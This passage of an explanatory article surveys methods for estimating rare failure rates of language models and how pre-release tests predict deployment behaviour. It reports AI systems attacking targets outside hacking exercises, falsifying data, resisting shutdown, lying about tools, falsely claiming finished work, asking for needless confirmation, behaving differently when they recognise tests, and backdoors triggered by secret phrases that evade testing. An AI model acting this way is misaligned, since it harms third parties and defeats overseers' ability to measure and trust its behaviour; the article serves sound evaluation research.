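| CWE-400, earlier version | 2.9% | 99% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

In the first row, reweighting gave a rate about 77 times too low. The estimate looked precise because its 95% interval was narrow, from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct figure. In the second row, a rare failure came up once and made the reweighted estimate 11 times too high. Extrapolation did better in both cases because it doesn't require a sample of every kind of failure. However, it relies on the line staying straight, and in the third row its estimate was five times too high.

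In practice, a tester can't check the coverage, because measuring it requires the direct sampling that the method is meant to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but agreement doesn't prove that both are right.

Reichherzer and colleagues also tested the effect of moving the altered model too far from the original. With two extra steps of α, all 35 reweighted estimates stayed within a factor of three of the direct figures. With three extra steps, the typical error was only 33%, but one estimate was 283 times too low. The sample at three steps did not include an answer that had supplied 99.1% of the same estimate at two.

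Even the direct counts depend on a sound criterion for failure. In the CWE-502 task, the model had to write code that reads a file safely. In the later version shown in the table, all the failures found by direct sampling used the safe method to read the file, but failed the benchmark's security test because they didn't handle an error message. Direct sampling therefore accurately measured how often the code failed the test, but not how often it was unsafe.

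### Learning which inputs fail

Importance sampling can also steer the choice of inputs. Kim and colleagues did this with their nine school maths problems, varying the names and numbers. A few values caused a large share of the failures, so a program could learn which values to test more often.

They used the cross-entropy method, which Rubinstein introduced in 1999. Cross-entropy here measures how poorly a distribution predicts the failures, and each round of the method adjusts the test distribution to reduce it. The procedure works as follows:

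1. Start with every value of every name and number equally likely, and draw a batch of problems.
2. Run the model and keep the problems it gets wrong.
3. For each name and number, calculate how often each value appears among the failures, weighting each failure by P(x)/Q(x).
4. Move the test distribution a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, mix in some draws from the original distribution, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

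Without the weights in step 3, a value that came up often only because the program was already sampling it more heavily would look even more dangerous in the next round.

In the juggling problem, the fraction of blue balls can take 31 values, so 2/7 initially comes up in about 3% of problems. If 2/7 accounts for 82% of the weighted failures in every round, its share of the test problems rises to 11% after one round and to about 55% after ten. The test then includes 2/7 about 17 times as often as at the start, so each failure on a 2/7 problem counts for about a seventeenth as much.

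Uniform sampling typically needed between 1 and 17 times as many problems as this method to reach the same precision. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit, it needed 156 times as many. When failures were spread widely, the method needed almost as many problems as uniform sampling. This happened with the same model on a problem about popcorn, where it failed 2.6% of the time.

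The size of the saving also depended on how the researchers defined a failure. They had each model answer a problem several times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. This filters out occasional slips and leaves the problems a model consistently gets wrong. The 156-fold saving was for a vote among 16 answers, and it fell to about threefold with 8 answers and almost disappeared with 4. People usually see a single answer, and in that case the failure rate would be higher and the method less effective.

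Most estimated rates had a relative error of about 1%, small enough to separate models that look the same on an ordinary test. One problem asked for the combined length of several small fish as a percentage of the length of the animal they were attached to. The table shows results for a majority vote among 16 answers.

| Model | Estimated failure rate | Accuracy | Chance of a perfect score on 1,000 problems |
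|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0254% | 99.97% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.0328% | 99.97% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0614% | 99.94% | 54% |

Qwen failed about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss, but each model would more likely than not get a perfect score on a 1,000-problem test. The models' ranking also changed from problem to problem. On a question about dice, Gemini failed 0.34% of the time, compared with 2.6% for gpt-oss and 7.2% for Qwen. Even within school maths, a failure rate for one kind of problem doesn't show which model is more reliable overall.

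The paper's title refers to "five nines", or 99.999% accuracy, but the lowest failure rate the researchers measured was about 0.017%, or 99.98% accuracy. When a model made no mistakes, they could give only an upper bound of 0.00053%. They calculated this bound by resampling stored answers to about 100,000 versions of each problem, which is weaker evidence than a million fresh tests.

The method also needs some failures to learn from, so if a batch contains none, the test distribution doesn't change. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a batch of 500 problems has only a 0.5% chance of containing a failure. A yes-or-no criterion doesn't help at this stage, because it gives the same result for a problem the model nearly got wrong as for one it easily got right.

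### Climbing through levels of severity

When testers can score how bad an output is, they can use near misses to find their way to the failures. Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001 for engineering problems, breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. Suppose a failure is an answer longer than 20,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces. Its probability is

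P(over 20,000) = P(over a) × P(over b, given over a) × P(over 20,000, given over b),

where a and b are shorter lengths. If each factor is 10%, the product is one in 1,000, but the tester only ever has to measure probabilities of 10%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied this to language models in a system called RareTrap. It starts by running 1,000 random prompts and sets the first level at the length that the longest 10% of answers exceed. It then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts behind those answers and discards any change that takes the answer back below the level. This produces a new set of 1,000 prompts whose answers all exceed the first level, and the longest 10% of those answers set the next level. RareTrap repeats this until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target length.

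The random changes also have to account for how likely each prompt was in the original distribution, or multiplying the probabilities would give the wrong result. Small changes are hard to define for text, so RareTrap represents each prompt as a list of 200 random numbers and converts it into 40 tokens using a small language model. A small change to the numbers then changes some of the tokens. The method needs only the target model's answers, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can't inspect.

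| Model and reasoning setting | Levels, in tokens | Prompts run | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 492 → 1,022 → 2,243 → 6,000 | 3,700 | 0.023% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 878 → 1,719 → 8,118 → 20,000 | 3,700 | 0.034% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 3,706 → 20,000 | 1,900 | 1.3% |

For Claude at the high setting, the three intermediate levels each contribute a factor of 0.1, and 33.5% of the last set of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%. The first set used 1,000 prompts and each of the other three used 900 new ones, for a total of 3,700. Running 3,700 prompts directly would have produced about one failure.

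If the prompts in each set were independent, the relative error of this estimate would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to match it. The real error is larger because many of the prompts are slight variations on one another. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts produce the failure, RareTrap skips the levels and reports that share.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, running RareTrap five times in each. The average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling in all four. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

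They also warn against reading the results as estimates of how common the behaviour is in use. The prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a random procedure, and are very unlike what people write. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Some results also depended heavily on which small model generated the prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong answers to 54.5% of the prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of those built with Qwen3-0.6B. Both figures can be correct because they describe different input distributions.

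Testers can still use RareTrap to compare models on the same prompts. With prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the open models' rates of overlong answers ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. To estimate a rate in actual use, they would need inputs that resemble real conversations.

Severity scores can also steer the search through a model's possible answers to a single prompt. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their program repeatedly kept the beginning of a story, had the model rewrite the rest, and favoured versions with a higher reading age. After reweighting the results to correct for this preference, they could estimate the frequency of stories orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could reach with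 the same amount of generated text. Some of these estimates changed substantially when the researchers doubled the length of the search, so they are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Methods that follow a score depend on a gradual path to the failure. They work well for overlong answers because a 5,000-token answer is a step towards a 20,000-token one. There may be no such path when a model suddenly gives a dangerous dose in an otherwise normal answer, and the search could then miss the failure without any warning, just as importance sampling can.

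### Why red-teaming doesn't give a rate

Developers also look for rare failures by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Like steered sampling, this concentrates on inputs likely to cause failures. But a red team usually doesn't record how likely its search was to try each input, or how common that input is in use, so nobody can calculate the weights needed to turn its findings into a failure rate.

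Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts and 50 succeed. The 5% success rate measures how well the team attacks as much as how often the model fails. Those 50 inputs would cause at most one failure per billion queries if they together made up one in a billion queries from ordinary users, but up to a million if they made up one in 1,000. Even if the team knew how common the inputs were, it could calculate only a minimum failure rate, because it wouldn't know how many failures it had missed.

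Engineers who test aircraft and driverless cars in simulation treat finding failures and estimating their rate as separate tasks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Stanford AI Lab explains that estimating this probability requires knowing how likely the system is to face different conditions.

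The difference matters when a developer tests a fix. If a second red team finds fewer failures after the fix, the model may have improved, or the team may have searched less well. The developer can tell which happened by measuring the failure rate on the same input distribution before and after the fix, if the estimates are precise enough and the fix hasn't moved the failures to inputs that the altered distribution doesn't cover.

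Red-teaming is better suited to disproving a claim that a model never does something, since one confirmed failure is enough, and to finding inputs that an attacker might exploit. A red team can also try ideas that no one built into a sampling method, so it may find kinds of failure that steered sampling misses. A tester can then extend the altered distribution to cover those failures and estimate how common they are.

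## Can rare failure rates be extrapolated from small tests?

Steered sampling has to produce some failures before it can estimate how common they are. A search may never find any, and Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. Extrapolation avoids both problems. The tester measures how close a model comes to failing on a modest number of inputs, looks for a pattern, and extends it to inputs too rare to appear in the test.

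### Forecasting the riskiest query

A test of 1,000 queries with no failures looks the same whether the riskiest query had a 1% chance of failing or a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use this hidden difference to forecast what will happen with many more queries. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a set of test queries and estimate each one's per-query failure probability, p. A tester can sample many answers to each query, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer.
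2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the top 0.1% of queries, the second highest the top 0.2%, and so on.
4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score, fit a straight line to the ten points, and extend it to rarer queries.

The double logarithm lets ψ take any value even though a probability can't exceed 1, so every point on the extended line converts back to a valid probability.

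The line has the equation

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −ln n, so

−ln n = aQ(n) + b, which gives Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

In the paper, this last formula has −b instead of +b. That appears to be a mistake, because the −b version doesn't follow from the line above it, and Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula with +b.

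Converting the score back gives −ln p = e^(−Q(n)), which equals a constant times n^(1/a). Since a is negative, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test, the top 1% of queries have a failure probability of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% at least 0.001. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and the forecast is that each further tenfold increase in n will reduce it by a quarter of its current value.

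| One query in | −ln p | Failure probability of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 1.23 | 0.29 |

If p had continued its original tenfold rise, it would have reached 1 at a million queries and 10 at ten million, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

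The same line forecasts behavior frequency, the share of queries whose failure probability p exceeds a threshold. In this example, about one query in 6.6 million would fail at least 10% of the time. Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all queries, by drawing simulated queries from the measured probabilities and the forecast tail.

Forecasts far beyond the test size are very sensitive to the slope. If the value measured at the top 0.1% of queries had been 0.0006 or 0.0016 instead of 0.001, the forecast for a billion queries would have been 13% or 47% instead of 29%.

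### Why the line might be straight

The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. By the theory's central theorem, if the maximum of a sample, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must be one of three types. In the tail of one type, the Gumbel distribution, each equal increase in score divides the share of queries that score higher by about the same factor. This tail is a straight line on the plot in step 4.

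Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type because of an analogy with training. As developers use more computing power to train a language model, its average −ln p on the correct next word falls roughly as a power law. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p for the worst query might fall the same way. They offer this as intuition and rely mainly on experiments to show that the Gumbel assumption works.

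The theorem does not guarantee a straight line at the sample sizes testers use. If the scores follow a bell curve, for example, their maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, but the plot keeps bending downwards. A straight line through the top 1% and the top 0.1% would put the one-in-a-million score at 5.4 standard deviations above the mean. That forecast would be too pessimistic, because the true figure is 4.8 and a score of 5.4 occurs only about once in 27 million.

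### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers calculated the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both would respond with one specific harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 or more.

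They compared this with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries affect the forecast as much as risky ones. The table shows the average error in powers of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 5,000) |
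| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 300) |

The behavior frequency figures are for a single keyword in the harmful sentence, because the probability of the whole sentence was usually tiny.

Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues report a figure of 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was much larger than a factor of ten, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than that. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

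The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Counting only a fixed sentence as a failure is narrow, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when assuming that no later query would be worse than the worst test query. When no test query failed more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast had predicted this in 75% of cases.

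The researchers also tested questions on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that give a model its role, using about 100,000 versions. The average error in the predicted worst-case probability was 5 percentage points for their method and 12 for the log-normal method. When they combined ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well.

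All these forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues argue that this is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but in the worked example the extra extrapolation raises the forecast from 0.001 to 0.29.

Estimating the probabilities can also take a lot of computation. With 100 sampled answers per query, a tester usually sees no failures when the failure probability p is well below 1%. Angell and colleagues measured smaller probabilities with importance sampling and used them in an extreme value forecast. However, their test was easy. They used 30% of 7,725 queries to forecast the other 70% and split the queries at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both sets.

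### Where the forecasts go wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the forecast error to noise, because the line depends on only ten points, and part to bias, because the usual way of assigning a rarity to each point makes the line rise too fast on average. Even when the true tail was perfectly straight, the average forecast from a test of 44 prompts to a deployment of 891 was as high as it should have been for a deployment 2.7 times as large. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Testers can remove the bias, but not the noise, by adjusting the assigned rarities.

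Another part of the forecast error comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off. The rest of the error comes from rare kinds of input missing from the test. The line then describes only the common kinds, so the forecast can be far too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on real prompts, using messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. They calculated the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

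In a related analysis of one of these models, Qwen3-0.6B, the direction of the error depended on the size of the test. Forecasts for ten times as many prompts as the test contained were on average too low when the test had 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000. A developer can't correct for an error of unknown direction by adding a fixed safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose reducing forecast error by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a simulated deployment, then fine-tune the model to make the forecast from one to the other more accurate. They tried this on a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891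 prompts had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and made leaks much less likely.

An accurate forecast doesn't by itself mean a safer model. When the researchers removed a safeguard from the training and kept the same split throughout, the forecast error still fell, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs examples of the rare attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on kinds of prompt the training had covered, so it may not help with attacks nobody has thought of.

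### Extrapolating from a model's internal activity

A tester with access to a model's internals can estimate a rare failure rate by extrapolating from the model's computations just before it chooses a word. Wu and Hilton compared this approach with importance sampling on three small language models with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a real failure, they used the model picking one particular word (strictly, a token) as the most likely next word.

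The researchers used eight input distributions, including random English words, fragments of computer code, and "He screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to find the true rates, and chose target words with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,536 (2^16) model runs. At a rate of one in a million, direct sampling has about a 6% chance of producing at least one example in that many runs.

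A language model calculates a score for every word in its vocabulary and outputs the word with the highest score. The simpler of Wu and Hilton's two methods measures the gap between the highest score and the target word's score on each test input, then fits a bell curve to those gaps. If the gap averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, the model outputs the target only when the gap is five standard deviations smaller than average. Under a bell curve, the chance of that is about one in 3.5 million.

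The other method uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network from which it calculates the scores. It splits each run's activations into the part along a direction chosen because it matters for the target word and the part that remains. It then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial runs in which the target word gets the highest score.

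Suppose the target wins only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 runs. The budget would produce about 6.5 examples of each value, and so about 43 winning combinations out of 4.3 billion, an estimated rate of one in 100 million. This estimate is right if the two parts are independent, but the true rate is zero if the network never produces both values together. The method ensures that the parts are uncorrelated, which doesn't guarantee that they are independent.

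Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true rate p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, so the loss penalizes underestimates much more. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
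| Best single guess for every word | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each input word altered separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, words altered in combination | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models. It used the target word's score to choose input changes that made the model more likely to output that word, and often found real examples. The recombination method improved with a larger budget but levelled off at a worse result. Wu and Hilton concluded that its main problem was the independence assumption, which more data can't fix.

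They still want methods that don't need an example of the failure. Their argument uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate a rate of zero. But anyone who knows that the codes behave like random numbers can estimate the rate as one in 2^256 without finding an example.

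Their other reason is that a developer could fine-tune a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an estimate based on internal activity could reduce failures that no search has found, if it lowers the true rate and not just the estimate.

### Which estimate is better?

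The ranking of these methods depends on the scoring rule. Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero whenever it finds no examples, and the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester who needs an estimate doesn't have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace it with a loss that stays finite at zero:

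∫ (u − p)(u + ε)^(−α) du, from u = p to u = q.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. With ε = 0 and α = 2, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gives about the same loss as one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu also multiply each loss by p^(α − 2), so that the same relative error counts about equally for rates of one in a billion and one in 100,000. A tester still minimises the loss by reporting the true rate.

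They applied it to Wu and Hilton's methods on the same eight distributions. They also added their own method, which approaches the failure in stages, like subset simulation, but changes the model's activations instead of its input. Without the adjustment to the estimates, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest words. The recombination method didn't return zeros, but its estimates were too high, most of all for the rarest words.

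With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, recombination did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. That bias might be acceptable when deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough, but it would mislead someone dividing a testing budget among many possible failures about which are most common.

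Even the rates treated as true in this comparison are uncertain. A word with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a typical error of about 48%.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A tester can also start from a less safe variant of the model, in which failures that are rare in the safe model are common. Developers often have a version with less safety training, and anyone can remove much of an open model's tendency to refuse.

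The tester blends the two models by mixing the scores they give each possible next word. As in the fine-tuning method described earlier, the tester measures failures where they are common and extrapolates along a roughly straight line back to the safe model. Here the trend is roughly straight at failure rates below about 50%, and the tester estimates its slope from several blends instead of one.

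Blending worked well for ranking harmful requests to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The task was to identify which requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries, among those it had refused 100 times in a row. Blending was as accurate as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. This is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are accurate, because a method can rank requests correctly while getting every rate wrong by the same large factor.

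No theorem guarantees that the trend will follow a straight line, and the unsafe variant may fail in different ways from the safe model. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in 100,000 answers because it misplaces a decimal point, and once in a million because it confuses two drugs. If the unsafe variant often confuses drugs but never misplaces decimal points, the line will reflect only the drug confusions. The estimate will be about one in a million, when the true rate is about eleven in a million.

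### A secret trigger

All these methods assume that ordinary behaviour contains some information about the rare failure. This assumption fails if someone has tampered with a model's training so that it gives dangerous answers whenever a query contains a secret nonsense phrase, and behaves normally otherwise. If one query in 10 million contains the phrase, a test of 1,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of including it. A service that handles a billion queries a day would produce 100 of these failures daily.

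The ten highest scores in the test come from queries without the phrase, so they could lie on a perfectly straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum note more generally that when a model's scores on common inputs reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on the common inputs can work. Importance sampling can't find the phrase step by step if an almost correct phrase has no effect. Activations recorded on ordinary queries may show nothing unusual, and blending the model with an unsafe variant only shows how the model fails on the requests in the test.

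Wu and Hilton are concerned about a similar case, in which a model misbehaves only when it detects signs that it is no longer being tested. They suggest estimating the failure rate over a distribution of inputs broad enough that every possible real input has at least a tiny probability. The estimate would have to come from the mechanism inside the model that recognises the trigger, much as knowing how SHA-256 works lets us calculate the probability of a code that nobody can find. Their recombination method is an early step towards this, but it uses only the activations just before the final scores, and it already struggled with four-layer models.

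Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not cover an attacker who learned the phrase and put it in every query.

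## How well do tests before release predict failures in use?

Even if a test measures a model's failure rate exactly, the rate in use can differ because users send different inputs from those in the test.

### How use differs from a test

Users often leave out instructions that a careful test author would include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A tester who always stated the rule would report the 0.4% rate, even though users who forgot to state it would see a rate closer to 12%. Single answers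 were similarly sensitive to Angell and colleagues' rewordings.

Use also changes over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the weekly rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new system prompts.

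Attackers can keep trying inputs until one works. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of at least one success. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 stronger, hand-picked attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

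### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were better at this than their predecessors.

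A model's awareness that it is being tested can make its test results look better or worse than its behaviour in use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered how aware models were of being tested. The models' safety-related behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions.

In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, invalidly, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence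 even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included a mention about half the time that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had only three days for testing.

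Counting how often a model says it is being tested doesn't show how often it recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned them in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic also looks for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it linked these signs to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts but gave little indication of how the choices changed, as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Nobody can correct the measured failure rate for test recognition without knowing the size and direction of its effect.

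### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to avoid these problems by testing new models on real conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour and add them to the list of known ones.
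4. Have a judge check every answer for each kind on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, use the same judge on real conversations with the new model, and compare the results.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from business accounts or outside software that uses OpenAI's models.

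The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

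| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

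The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also forecast that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts half as often, but GPT-5.4 fabricated them more often.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

OpenAI's usual safety test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism. Williams and colleagues looked at the 13 cases in which the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The simulation's accuracy was 84% when they also included misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools.

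Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so couldn't predict a direction. The sample is also small, so 12 out of 13 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 64% to almost 100%. For changes smaller than 1.5 times, the simulation was right in only 8 of 14 cases, about as often as guessing, and Challenging Prompts was right in 9.

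The simplest forecast is that a new model will fail as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but slightly worse on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance. The no-change forecast was more accurate for the other nine: harassment, self-harm, emotional reliance, mental health, fabricated facts, calculator hacking, concealed uncertainty, claims of real-world experience and false claims of finished work. The simulation was also more accurate than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of disallowed content, but not for harassment, self-harm or violence.

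Williams and colleagues note that the simulation beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference comes from the grouping itself, because the no-change forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change. But a no-change forecast can never predict an increase, so the simulation can be useful even when it is no more accurate on average.

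### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in failure rates had to come from how the simulation ran. Such differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by changes in what users wrote.

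The researchers think the main problem was that they generated answers with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this. Tools are harder to simulate because a web search may give different results a month later, and letting an unreleased coding agent change real files could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

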